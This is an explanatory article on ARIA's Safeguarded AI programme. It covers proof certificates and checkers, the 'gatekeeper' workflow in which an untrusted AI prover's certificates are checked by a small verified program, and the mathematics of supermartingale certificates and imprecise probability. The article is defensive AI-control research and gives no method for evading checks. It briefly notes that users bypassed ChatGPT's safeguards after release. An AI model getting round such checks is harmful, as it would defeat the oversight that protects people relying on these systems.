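# Proof certificates and verifiers in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and the theory they need

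## What a proof certificate is and how ARIA planned to use it

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It started in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027, with a budget of £59m according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original aim was to make very capable AI systems usable where a mistake could do serious damage, such as in an electricity grid, without anyone having to trust the AI. The AI would submit its work with a proof that the work was safe, and a small program that people understood well would check the proof. A proof certificate is the data that makes this check possible. One part of the programme, Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1, "Theory"), pays for the mathematics that these certificates need.

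### Answers that come with evidence

The idea is older than the programme and isn't specific to AI. For example, checking by hand whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers means trying one divisor after another until 83 works. But anyone who is told that 83 × 97 = 8,051 can confirm it in under a minute. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take many computers months, while multiplying them takes a fraction of a second.

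If the factors multiply to give the number, they are correct, whether they came from a number theorist, a lucky guess, a buggy program or a liar.

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues gave this idea a general form. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is correct. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate, or witness, w. A separate program, the checker, then reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x. In the example, x is 8,051, y is the answer "not prime", and w is the pair 83 and 97. The checker multiplies the pair to confirm that the product is 8,051. It also has to confirm that both numbers are bigger than 1, because otherwise it would accept 1 × 7 as proof that 7 isn't prime.

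A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still reject a true one. If it is given 83 and 98 as factors of 8,051, it will reject them even though 8,051 does have factors, so a rejection shows only that this certificate failed. A claim that a number is prime needs a different sort of certificate, because failing to find factors doesn't prove that there are none.

McConnell and colleagues require that a certificate w be easy to check, and that it be easy to see why a valid w makes the output y correct. A complete log of a program's execution meets only the first requirement. Someone could check the log line by line, confirm that the program ran as written, and still not know whether the program was right. An AI system's own account of how it reached a decision has the same weakness, or a worse one.

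A checker can be much shorter than the program it checks. In LEDA, a software library of algorithms, a program that pairs up as many points of a network as possible takes 280 lines of code, and its checker takes 26. A program that tests whether a network can be drawn on paper without any connections crossing takes 900 lines, and its checkers take 130 in total. It is realistic to prove such short checkers correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes doing this for checkers from LEDA with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

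Producing a certificate can take extra computing time. For one network problem (whether a network stays in one piece after losing any two points), the best certifying method that McConnell and colleagues knew was slower than the best ordinary one. They also describe devising a suitable certificate as a still-developing art form. That is a warning for ARIA, because there is no ready-made certificate for the claim that an AI-run power grid is safe.

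### Why the searcher can be an AI that nobody trusts

The prover is whatever searches for the certificate, which can be a person, a conventional solver or an AI system. It can be unreliable or even hostile, because a sound checker rejects any invalid certificate. The prover can therefore become far more capable than the people relying on it without needing a larger checker.

AI systems already do this kind of search on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody is going to read them all, but nobody needs to if the checker is sound and the listed properties are the ones people actually care about.

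Stating the right property is much harder for physical systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment can behave, including how it responds to the AI system's actions. The specification is a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier provides a certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

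Suppose an AI controls the batteries on a regional power grid. The world model would cover demand, weather, line failures and how voltages react when a battery charges. The specification might require the chance of a blackout on any given day to stay below 1 in 10,000. This requirement could not be written formally without a world model. One could limit the controller's outputs, such as how fast it discharges the batteries, but only a model of the grid connects those outputs to blackouts.

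The word "verifier" is ambiguous. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the part that provides the certificate, which includes the prover's work, while other authors use it for the program that checks the certificate. The two jobs require very different levels of trust, so it is safer to speak of a prover and a checker. ARIA's own documents mostly use the term "proof checker".

The same paper grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary testing sits near the bottom. Level 9 gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the figure given. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that level 9 is enough for formal proofs. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check such a proof, so people need to understand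 that code but not the proof itself.

### The gatekeeper workflow

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, turned these parts into a procedure for deploying AI. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, called the safeguard a "gatekeeper".

The procedure starts with several specialised copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of the day). One copy discusses the risks and benefits of a deployment with the people it would affect, and drafts pieces of the specification. Others draft pieces of the world model from conversations with scientists, published papers and data. Each piece enters a version control system (software that records every change to a shared document) as a proposed patch, and people review every patch. Human judgement matters most at this step, because any later proof is about the resulting world model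 and specification, and applies to the real grid only as far as the world model fits it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, then adapts a frontier model into a controller that does its job well and is easy to verify. Proving things about a huge neural network in every situation may be hopeless. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for TA1.1 proposals, the most promising way around this is to have a powerful AI run the system in normal conditions, with a backup controller ready to take over. The certificate then has to show that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state the powerful AI could bring about within a short time.

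Another AI searches for the certificate, and a formally verified checker checks it. If the checker accepts it, the operators deploy exactly the system that the certificate describes. Otherwise, they don't deploy it, and training or search continues.

Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow limits the AI systems that draft models and specifications to roughly human-level ability, but allows those that produce the controller and its proof to be strongly superhuman. This fits how certificates work, because people have to catch the drafters' mistakes themselves, whereas the checker catches the prover's.

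The thesis contrasts this with the way developers test models now. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set Q of questions to a model, sample its answers and release it if unsafe answers are rare enough. Written out, the test is:

average over all q in Q of P(the answer to q is unsafe) ≤ p

The guarantee that Dalrymple wanted instead refers to an infinite family I of plausible initial conditions C of the deployment environment:

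for every C in I: P(the trajectory starting from C is unsafe) ≤ p

A trajectory here is the whole course of events that follows, including the AI system's actions and the world's responses. The two lines look alike but can give very different results. Suppose there are 1,000 test situations, p is 0.1%, and the system is perfectly safe in 999 of them but certain to cause a disaster in the last. The average probability of disaster is exactly 0.1%, so the system passes the first test. It fails the second because the probability is 100% in one situation, which an attacker could exploit or which could arise through bad luck.

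Users can also go outside Q, by phrasing a request in a way that no tester tried or by building the model into a larger program that calls it repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. More testing makes Q bigger, but Q stays finite, and only a proof can cover an infinite family. The proof covers only the conditions in I, so leaving a condition out of I is as dangerous as leaving a question out of Q, although I is written down for people to inspect.

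In *Safeguarded AI*, a later text of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) said it was uncertain whether AI proof search could feasibly produce certificates. He added a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation whose estimates provably approach the right value the longer it runs. Checking such a record confirms that the calculation followed its rules and used random numbers from a verifiable source. The calculation produces an estimate of the probability of harm, which may still be too low when the calculation stops.

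### What TA1.1 had to deliver

All of this has to be written in a formal language. In its April 2024 call, ARIA asked TA1.1 researchers for syntax, the rules for building expressions, and for formal semantics, the exact mathematical meaning of each expression. The languages had to cover world models, specifications, neural network controllers and certificates, along with incremental changes to them. Soundness depends on the semantics, because until "this controller meets this specification" has an exact meaning, nobody can prove that a checker accepts it only when it is true.

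ARIA wanted the result as a single dissertation-length reference document with one lead author. It set aside up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It funded this area first because most of the programme's thesis depended on whether such attempts made progress.

TA1.2, the "Backend", was supposed to build the software, apart from early research code and work in proof assistants, which TA1.1 would do. ARIA (2025) describes the backend as a computational implementation of the TA1.1 language. It would store the models and their versions, run the checks, and return a counterexample or a useful error message when a proof failed. ARIA compares TA1.1's role to Edgar Codd's in the development of databases. In 1970 Codd defined the relational model, a mathematical account of data in tables, which led to the query language SQL.

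### How the plan changed

The AI components of the gatekeeper belonged to a separate machine-learning area, then called TA2. ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18m grant to host all of that work, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It never made the award. In an interview published on 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money. Dalrymple had also come to think it more likely than not that the selection would end with no winner.

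That reasoning has held up well for proof search, since Anthropic's 123 libraries came less than a year later. It is less obviously right for the other half of the cancelled work, which was training controllers to be easy to verify, because getting better at writing proofs doesn't make a general-purpose model itself easier to verify.

In the applications area, ARIA also dropped a planned call for a second round of cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical equipment. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a chat interface open to everyone. This demonstration made most sense if developers might withhold high-risk models from general release, a hypothesis ARIA now considers falsified.

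Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, has only two technical areas, tooling and applications. It moves the £18m into tooling, an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. TA1.1 keeps its name and task.

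Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The obstacle then was the human labour the proofs required, which AI may remove. ARIA has a £20m call open for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. Other teams will then try to break the software.

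The programme's biggest retreat is political. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible within 15 years and would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Dalrymple argued that under those conditions the leading powers could settle into a cooperative Nash equilibrium, where none of them gains by breaking ranks alone, and use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on such a workflow has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Certificates, which the first plan required before a powerful AI system could act at all, would now mostly provide assurance about things that AI systems make, above all code. The systems themselves may be running anywhere.

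The technical core is nearly unchanged. AI still does the searching, the checker is still small and trusted, and people still audit the specifications and assumptions. The controller with a monitor and a certified backup remains as a possible later application. Verified software is the nearest target, since a program moves through discrete steps and its proof can often give a simple yes. Ammann wants to move on to continuous and probabilistic systems such as energy grids and medical devices, where a certificate has to bound a probability.

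## How a certificate proves a bound on a probability

A power grid can fail in infinitely many ways, so nobody can prove that blackouts are rare by checking every possible course of events. A supermartingale certificate instead uses a function on the states of the system, which anyone can test one step at a time. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) build on the most basic certificate of this kind, the stochastic invariant, which they trace to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner. ARIA paid for part of their work.

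### The rule and why it holds

A stochastic invariant consists of a region I, which is a set of states, and a function V that gives every state a number of zero or more. V works like a danger score, and it has to meet two conditions:

for every state s in I: the expected value of V one step after s ≤ V(s)

for every state s outside I: V(s) ≥ 1

The expected value is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in the world model. If both conditions hold, the probability that the system ever leaves I is at most V(start). For the grid, the set of all states without a blackout could serve as I, with the time of day as part of the state. Certifying the limit of 1 in 10,000 would require V to be 0.0001 or less at the start of the day.

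A gambler who starts with 10p, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or favour the casino has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever holding £1. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average wealth could rise, which such games don't allow. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

The proof follows the same line. Imagine freezing the system at the moment it leaves I. Before that moment V doesn't rise on average, and afterwards it doesn't change at all, so its expected value after any number of steps n is still at most V(start). By then, the runs that have left I have a V of at least 1, and the others have a V of at least 0. The average of V over all runs is therefore at least the share of runs that have left:

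P(the system leaves I within n steps) ≤ expected V after n steps ≤ V(start)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n. The chance of having left I can increase with n, but it never exceeds V(start), so V(start) also bounds the chance of *ever* leaving.

This is why one step from each state is enough. Wherever the system is after a million steps, the first condition has already covered the next one. The argument does assume that the next step depends only on the present state, and that the odds don't change over time. A grid whose batteries wear out breaks this assumption unless the state includes the wear. (Researchers have also begun to study how to monitor certificates while a system runs, as in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026).)

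### A random walk, worked in full

Suppose a counter starts at 10. At each step it goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and if it reaches 0 it stays there. This is the textbook gambler's ruin problem, and the probability that the counter ever reaches 0 is exactly (49/51)^10, or about 0.6703. Abate and colleagues use it as an example because anyone can compare the certified bound with the exact probability.

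Choose an upper limit y, say 50, and let I be the numbers from 0 to y − 1. The certificate uses this function:

V(x) = (1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^y)

To test the first condition, look at the only part that varies with x. Its average over the next step is

0.51 × (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 × (49/51)^(x−1) = (0.49 + 0.51) × (49/51)^x = (49/51)^x

So the expected next value of V equals its present value, which the rule allows. At 0 the walk stays put, so V does not change. The second condition also holds, because V is 1 at y and greater than 1 beyond it.

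With y = 50, V(10) is about 0.38, so the walk reaches 50 with probability at most 0.38. This alone doesn't give a lower bound on the probability of reaching 0, since the walk might in principle stay between the two limits for ever. A second function, W(x) = y − x, rules that out. Between the limits, W falls by 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per step on average. It starts at 40 and stays positive until the walk reaches 50, so the walk takes at most 40/0.02 = 2,000 steps on average to reach a limit. It therefore reaches one with probability 1, and the probability that it reaches 0 is at least 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

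Raising the upper limit to 100 improves the certified bound to 0.66, and a limit of 200 gives 0.6702. The bound falls short because the certificate counts all runs that reach the limit as failures, even those that would later drop to 0. Removing the limit doesn't work, because the walk can then drift upwards for ever and no function like W exists.

### A true claim that the checker must reject

The function U(x) = 1 − (49/51)^x, which omits the limit in V, is the exact probability of never reaching 0 from x. It meets the first condition, and because U(10) is 0.3297, it would certify a 0.6703 chance of reaching 0 from 10. But the second condition requires U to be at least 1 outside I, and at 50, just outside I, U is only about 0.86. A sound checker therefore has to reject this certificate, even though 0.6703 is the correct probability.

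Rejecting U is reasonable because the rule's conclusion about 0 depends on the chance of leaving I, which U would give as 0.33 when it is really 0.38. Dividing U by its value at y repairs the certificate and gives back V, the exact probability of leaving I. Abate and colleagues point out that this exact probability satisfies the rule for every system.

### Specifications that unfold over time

A grid operator may want the system to stay inside a region and also want every failed line to come back into service eventually. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

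Abate and colleagues handle temporal-logic specifications by attaching an automaton to the system. The automaton has finitely many states, follows a run and records its progress towards meeting the specification. A state of the combined system pairs a state of the original system with a state of the automaton, such as "the counter is at 57 and hasn't settled yet". A standard result turns any temporal-logic specification into one or more conditions of the form "if a run visits the set A infinitely often, it must also visit the set B infinitely often". For a single power line, A would contain the states in which the line is out and B those in which it works.

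Each of these conditions needs its own non-negative function, similar to W above. The function must fall by at least a fixed amount on average in A (outside B), may rise by a limited amount in B, and mustn't rise on average anywhere else. If a run kept returning to A and stopped visiting B, the function would have to keep falling for ever, which is impossible because it can't go below zero. So the specification holds with probability 1 for runs that stay in I. V bounds the chance of leaving I, as before, so the specification holds with probability at least 1 − V(start).

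A certificate for the opposite specification gives an upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, the same walk now starts at 50 and must stay at 10 or more until it settles at 100 or more for good. Two certificates together prove that the probability of meeting this specification is between 0.80 and 0.81.

### What the completeness theorems promise

A proof rule is complete if every true claim of the kind it covers has a certificate. Abate and colleagues prove that, for any margin above zero, there is a region I such that runs that stay in I meet the specification with probability 1, and the probability of staying in I is within that margin of the true probability of meeting the specification. If the system has finitely many states, the margin can be zero.

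This settles I and V, but a certificate also needs the functions that prove the probability-1 part, and for general temporal-logic specifications the rule used in 2025 could fail on systems that meet them. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, solved this problem in theory, but their certificates have whole probability distributions as values and are hard to find automatically. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, again with some ARIA funding, solved it using certificates whose values are ordinary numbers. These certificates are complete up to any chosen margin for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. That includes the random walk, but not a grid model with continuously varying voltages.

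The theorems guarantee that a suitable V exists, because the exact escape probability is itself a suitable V, but they don't provide a way to find one. The random walk has a simple formula for this probability, but for a power grid it is the unknown quantity that the certificate is meant to bound.

### Searching with polynomials

The prover can search for V by writing it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, such as c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², and doing the same for the other functions. The expected next value of V is then often another polynomial in the same unknowns. For the walk, it is 0.51·V(x+1) + 0.49·V(x−1). The prover then has to choose coefficients that make certain polynomial inequalities true at every state in a region.

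Theorems from algebra let the prover show that an inequality holds at every state without checking each state separately. For example, x and 50 − x are both non-negative on the region from 0 to 50, and so is any sum of their products with non-negative weights. If the prover can write the difference between the two sides of an inequality in this form, the inequality holds throughout the region. The prover then has to find only finitely many numbers, which a general-purpose solver can do. The solver can look for a controller's settings at the same time.

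Abate and colleagues ran this search with the Z3 solver in their 2025 paper. The table shows the bounds they got for two questions about the walk as they allowed polynomials of higher degree.

| Degree | Reaches 0 from 10 (truth: 0.670) | Time | Reaches 100 before falling below 10, from 50 (truth: 0.828) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 9 s | 0.610 to 1.000 | 5 s |
| 3 | 0.545 to 0.671 | 10 s | 0.709 to 0.974 | 7 s |
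| 4 | 0.601 to 0.671 | 24 s | 0.776 to 0.908 | 12 s |
| 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 88 s | 0.807 to 0.880 | 59 s |

The upper bounds in the first question are tight because the prover could use an exponential function, which has the right shape for this problem. The lower bounds come from polynomials, and after 88 seconds the solver's bound was still worse than the one the formula for V gives with a limit of 100. On two walks with even odds between fixed limits, where the escape probability is a straight line, the solver used quadratic templates and found the answers (about 1 in 6 and 1 in 4) almost exactly in 8 seconds. When the solver could also adjust the odds or another control setting, it met the target probabilities on five problems in 0.7 to 13 seconds.

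A month later, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, published a different certificate for the same class of specifications. Their acknowledgements don't mention ARIA. They tested the certificate on a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, changes at each step by a random amount between −2 and +1, and stops moving if it passes 100. For six specifications, including one that requires the walk to return to zero or below infinitely often, they certified a probability of 0.9999. This took between 0.35 and 172 seconds on a laptop. Finding a controller along with the certificate took up to 47 seconds.

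Straight-line functions can give such high figures here because the certificate must meet stricter conditions. The danger score has to fall by a fixed amount on average, and its change in any single step has to stay within a fixed range. The bound on the probability of failure then shrinks exponentially as the starting score moves away from danger. In the paper's worked example, the bound is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Because the conditions are stricter, some true claims have no certificate of this kind.

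These are respectable results for toy problems, but the state of the system in each one is a single number, plus the automaton's record. A polynomial of degree 5 has 6 coefficients in one variable and 53,130 in 20 variables, and 20 variables would describe only a small part of a grid. Henzinger and colleagues say that even the best solvers had difficulty with their examples. Better rules help somewhat. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that template searches succeed substantially more often when the functions don't have to be non-negative everywhere. Neither of the 2025 teams tried using a language model as the prover. A model that identified a problem as the gambler's ruin could write down the exponential formula directly.

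### Searching with neural networks

The other approach trains a neural network to serve as V. The prover adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a sample of states. This doesn't prove that they hold at the states in between, so a separate program then checks them over the whole region. If it finds a state where a condition fails, it returns that state as a counterexample, and the prover adds it to the sample and resumes training. This repeats until the program finds no failure, in which case the network is a neural certificate, or until time runs out.

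Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, trained neural controllers and neural certificates together to steer a point between opposite corners of a square of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every move. A controller trained on the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the method couldn't certify any probability of success for it. They then split the route into short trips between neighbouring rooms or a little further, and allowed the method up to four hours for each. It certified many of these trips, with guaranteed success rates such as 57.7% and 75.1%. The guarantees for consecutive trips multiply, so three trips at 70% would guarantee only 34% for the journey.

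That is far from 1 in 10,000, even in an environment with only two variables. However, the experiment is three years old, and because the certified figures are lower bounds, the controllers may have performed much better than those figures.

A newer idea is to get the certificate as a by-product of training the controller. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the future reward a controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), a paper with ARIA funding, proves that a constant minus the value function is a valid certificate if the reward is suitable and the controller reaches its goals quickly enough on average. Roughly, a good controller moves towards its reward, so the expected reward rises and the constant minus it falls.

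The paper's experiments use a 20 × 20 maze with a slippery floor, where a move goes sideways a third of the time. For each of eight specifications, they test one controller that always meets it and one that doesn't. The certificates were valid for all the controllers that always meet their specification and failed the check for all the others. PRISM, an independent tool, confirmed which controllers always meet their specification. So far the method covers only specifications that hold with probability 1, and PRISM can compute the answer without a certificate in a maze this small. The paper leaves neural networks and continuous systems to future work. It also says that no method based on training data yet exists for certifying temporal-logic specifications in general.

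### Sampling and learned estimates

Certificates are hard to find, so one alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be 0.9999^n, which drops to 5% at about n = 30,000. So 30,000 trials without a failure put the rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The number of trials needed doesn't grow with the number of variables, and the trials don't require a formula. Sampling is practical today for a large simulated grid, unlike a supermartingale certificate.

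But the result applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. A different starting state requires new trials, whereas the V for the random walk covers every starting state. With a limit of 200, for example, it guarantees a 13.5% chance of reaching 0 from 50. Sampling also works poorly for claims about the unlimited future. If a trial stops after a thousand steps with the walk at 35, the testers can't tell whether it would ever have reached 0. Žikelić and colleagues note that statistical methods usually don't apply when only an infinite run can show that a system has broken its specification.

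A trained network could also estimate the probability of harm directly, by weighing many hypotheses about how the world works against the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) explores safeguards of this type. Their advantage is that nobody has to choose one world model first. However, a network trained to approximate this weighing is guaranteed to be accurate only in the limit of unlimited training. After finite training, its estimate for a particular state may be too low, and no short check would reveal the error. A supermartingale certificate can be inaccurate in only one direction. The first certificate for the random walk gave a correct lower bound of 0.62 on the probability of reaching 0, though the actual probability is 0.6703.

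## What TA1.1 must supply: models and specifications under uncertainty

The world model for the random walk fits in one sentence, but a model of a power grid has to combine voltages that change continuously, lines that fail at random, repair crews who work through a queue, and perhaps a neural network that controls the batteries. Some of the probabilities are unknown. TA1.1 has to supply languages that can express all of this exactly.

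### Why ARIA rejected a single modelling language

Each existing language suits part of the job. Differential equations describe voltages, Markov processes describe random failures, and Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places) describe queues. ARIA argues in its 2026 thesis that choosing one of them would limit the possible applications from the start. Its 2024 thesis gives a more general reason, taken from the AI researcher Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*: the world is too complicated for people to build its concepts into a system by hand.

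ARIA therefore wants a "meta-ontology" rather than an ontology, which is a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world and how they relate. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people and AI systems can write such lists and connect them. For instance, a model of an epidemic may have to connect to a model of an electricity grid, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

Models must be able to have continuous states and infinitely many of them. A single model must also be able to represent both probability and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without assigned probabilities. In its April 2024 call, ARIA also asked for several ways to combine models of different types. One model's output might set another's parameters, two models might run side by side and agree at a shared boundary, or a system might switch between models, as when a storm puts a power grid into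 emergency mode.

The language should also let a checker confirm that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one, meaning that the simple model allows every behaviour the detailed one allows. A model of one large battery with a range of possible behaviours could then replace a model of 10,000 home batteries, and a limit on harm proved for the simple model would hold for the detailed one. When engineers change a component, they should have to redo only the part of the proof that depends on it. The language also has to represent neural networks with 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes. That size is enough for a dedicated controller but not for a frontier language model.

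### Two formulas for acceptable behaviour

The 2024 thesis gives an example of a safety specification. In simplified notation, it is:

P(someone is harmed with the AI acting, but would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Suppose we fix everything left to chance in one run of the world model, including the weather and every equipment failure. We run the model with the AI in control, then again with the same chance outcomes but with the AI doing nothing. The run counts against the AI if at least one person comes to harm the first time but not the second. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs must count against the AI.

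So the AI isn't to blame for harm that would have happened anyway. But rescues don't offset harm, so a run in which it saves a hundred people and injures one still counts against it.

The specification also needs a model that gives more than the overall rate of harm. Suppose 1% of runs end in harm with the AI and 1% without it. If the same runs end in harm either way, the AI has caused no harm. If they are different runs, the AI causes harm in 1% of runs, which is 100 times the limit. Measurements can't settle which is true, because each run can be observed only with the AI or without it. The choice of baseline also matters. If a grid would black out with no controller, almost no harm would count as caused by the AI when the baseline is "doing nothing".

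The thesis expects most proofs to consist of smaller claims of this form:

for every case θ: P(B is true at time t₁, given that A was true at time t₀) is between l and u

In a power grid, θ could range over the lines, A could be "this line has just failed" and B could be "this line is working". If t₁ is an hour after t₀ and the limits are 0.95 and 1, the claim is that any line that fails has at least a 95% chance of working an hour later. The times and limits may differ from line to line.

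### What an unknown probability costs

Suppose we know only that the random walk's upward probability lies between 0.51 and 0.52 at each step. It may vary from step to step in any way, and may even depend on the counter's position. The possible distributions for a step form a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. The call describes credal sets as an elegant baseline for combining probability with Knightian uncertainty.

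The certificate now has to hold for every distribution in the set. The old function V, built from (49/51)^x, fails because it rises on average when the upward probability is 0.52. Replacing 49/51 with 48/52 fixes this. The new V stays level on average at 0.52 and falls at any lower probability, so one certificate covers the whole range, however the probability varies within it. With a high upper limit, the certified probability of reaching 0 from 10 is about (48/52)^10, or 0.45, down from 0.67 when the upward probability was exactly 0.51.

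The certificate also needs the function W, which shows that the walk can't stay between the limits for ever. The worst case for W is 0.51, at the other end of the range, because the walk drifts upwards most slowly there. So certifying a single worst distribution isn't always enough.

Someone who thought the value was constant and equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.52 would put the chance of reaching 0 at 0.56. That estimate is reasonable, but too high if the true value is 0.52. The bound of 0.45 doesn't depend on which value anyone thinks is more likely.

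### Why the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to combine

If someone writes down "heads" or "tails" and then flips a fair coin, the two match with probability one half, whichever they wrote. If they can write after seeing the coin land, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

Grids contain both situations. The unknown resistance of a cable is fixed before any random event, while an attacker may watch the controller's random choices and then respond. A model in which the resistance can also respond to random events gives a valid but needlessly weak bound, while the bound can be false if the model fixes the attacker's actions in advance.

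The 2024 thesis names the "convex powerset of distributions" as one possible way to combine the two uncertainties. In this construction, a process results in a credal set. An unknown choice between two credal sets gives the smallest credal set that contains both. A coin flip between two credal sets averages every member of one with every member of the other.

The construction gives the right answer for the coin in each order. If the unknown choice comes first, both options lead to a match with probability one half, so the set contains only one half. If the coin comes first, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1 after heads and anything from 0 to 1 after tails, so the possible averages of the two also cover the whole range.

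The construction isn't commutative, which means that swapping two lines of a program can change the answer even when neither line uses the other's result. In a diagram of a grid, two unconnected components have no natural order, so the diagram wouldn't have a definite meaning. Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether naming the unknown choices could solve this problem.

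### Naming the unknown choices

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) developed such a solution in *Compositional imprecise probability*. They wanted programs to obey two ordinary rules. First, programmers should be able to swap lines that don't depend on each other and delete lines whose results are never used. Second, they should be able to move a line that appears in both branches of an "if" to before the "if".

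The paper tests these rules on two small programs. The first draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of "true" and "false" balls, then flips a fair coin. After heads, it returns red if the ball was "true" and green otherwise. After tails, it returns red if the ball was "true" and blue otherwise. The second program is the same except that after tails it uses a ball from a second urn, whose mix is also unknown.

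In the first program, green and blue are always equally likely. In the second, if the first urn holds only "true" balls and the second only "false" ones, blue comes up half the time and green never does. Yet Liell-Cock and Staton turn the first program into the second in six steps, using only the two rules and a renaming of variables. Any system that obeys both rules must therefore treat the programs as equal, although their credal sets differ.

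The mistake occurs at an intermediate step, where each branch draws from an unknown urn and the program doesn't specify whether it is the same urn. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming the urns. Two branches that both draw from urn a₁ share one unknown, while there are two unknowns if one draws from a₁ and the other from a₂. Renaming a variable can't turn a₁ into a₂, so the derivation no longer works.

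A program then becomes a function that takes a setting of the named unknowns and returns an ordinary probability distribution. For the first program, "true" gives red with certainty, and "false" gives green or blue with equal probability. The credal set consists of all mixtures of these two distributions.

The coin puzzle works the same way. With one named choice, a match has probability 1/2 for either setting, whatever the order of the program's lines. To model someone who writes after seeing the coin, the program needs one name for the choice after heads and another for the choice after tails. The four settings then give match probabilities of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and mixtures of the settings give every probability in between. So the modeller must state which unknowns can depend on which events.

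Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining programs in this way never gives a larger credal set than the convex-powerset construction, and sometimes gives a smaller one, which can support a stronger bound in a certificate. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal would mean either breaking the system's rules or treating different credal sets as the same. But their language has only finitely many outcomes and no loops, so it can't yet express even the random walk.

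### Certifying a whole from its parts

Another question from the workshop was whether proofs that the parts of a system are safe could yield a proof for the whole. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, with funding from ARIA, give a rule for this. Each part has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Its certificate has to establish two things:

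if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe

if the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee

Suppose the certificate for a battery station assumes that the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and guarantees that the station supplies at most 10 megawatts. The certificate for the rest of the grid assumes that the station supplies at most 12 megawatts, and guarantees a frequency between 49.6 and 50.4 hertz. Each guarantee is at least as strict as the assumption it has to satisfy, so the two certificates can be combined. If both parts start in safe states, their outputs meet the guarantees. Their inputs therefore meet the assumptions, and both parts are still in safe states one step later. The same argument applies to every later step.

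If the station's owner replaces the battery, engineers need a new certificate for the battery and a new check of the connections, but the rest of the proof remains valid. A battery that could supply 13 megawatts would fail the check even if its own certificate were correct. The rule covers only the signals in the model. If a fire could spread from the battery to a substation and the model had no connection for heat, the certificates would still be compatible, but the conclusion could be wrong about the real grid.

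A second rule in the paper covers sound abstraction. If a simpler machine tracks a detailed one step by step, a certificate for the simpler machine also holds for the detailed one.

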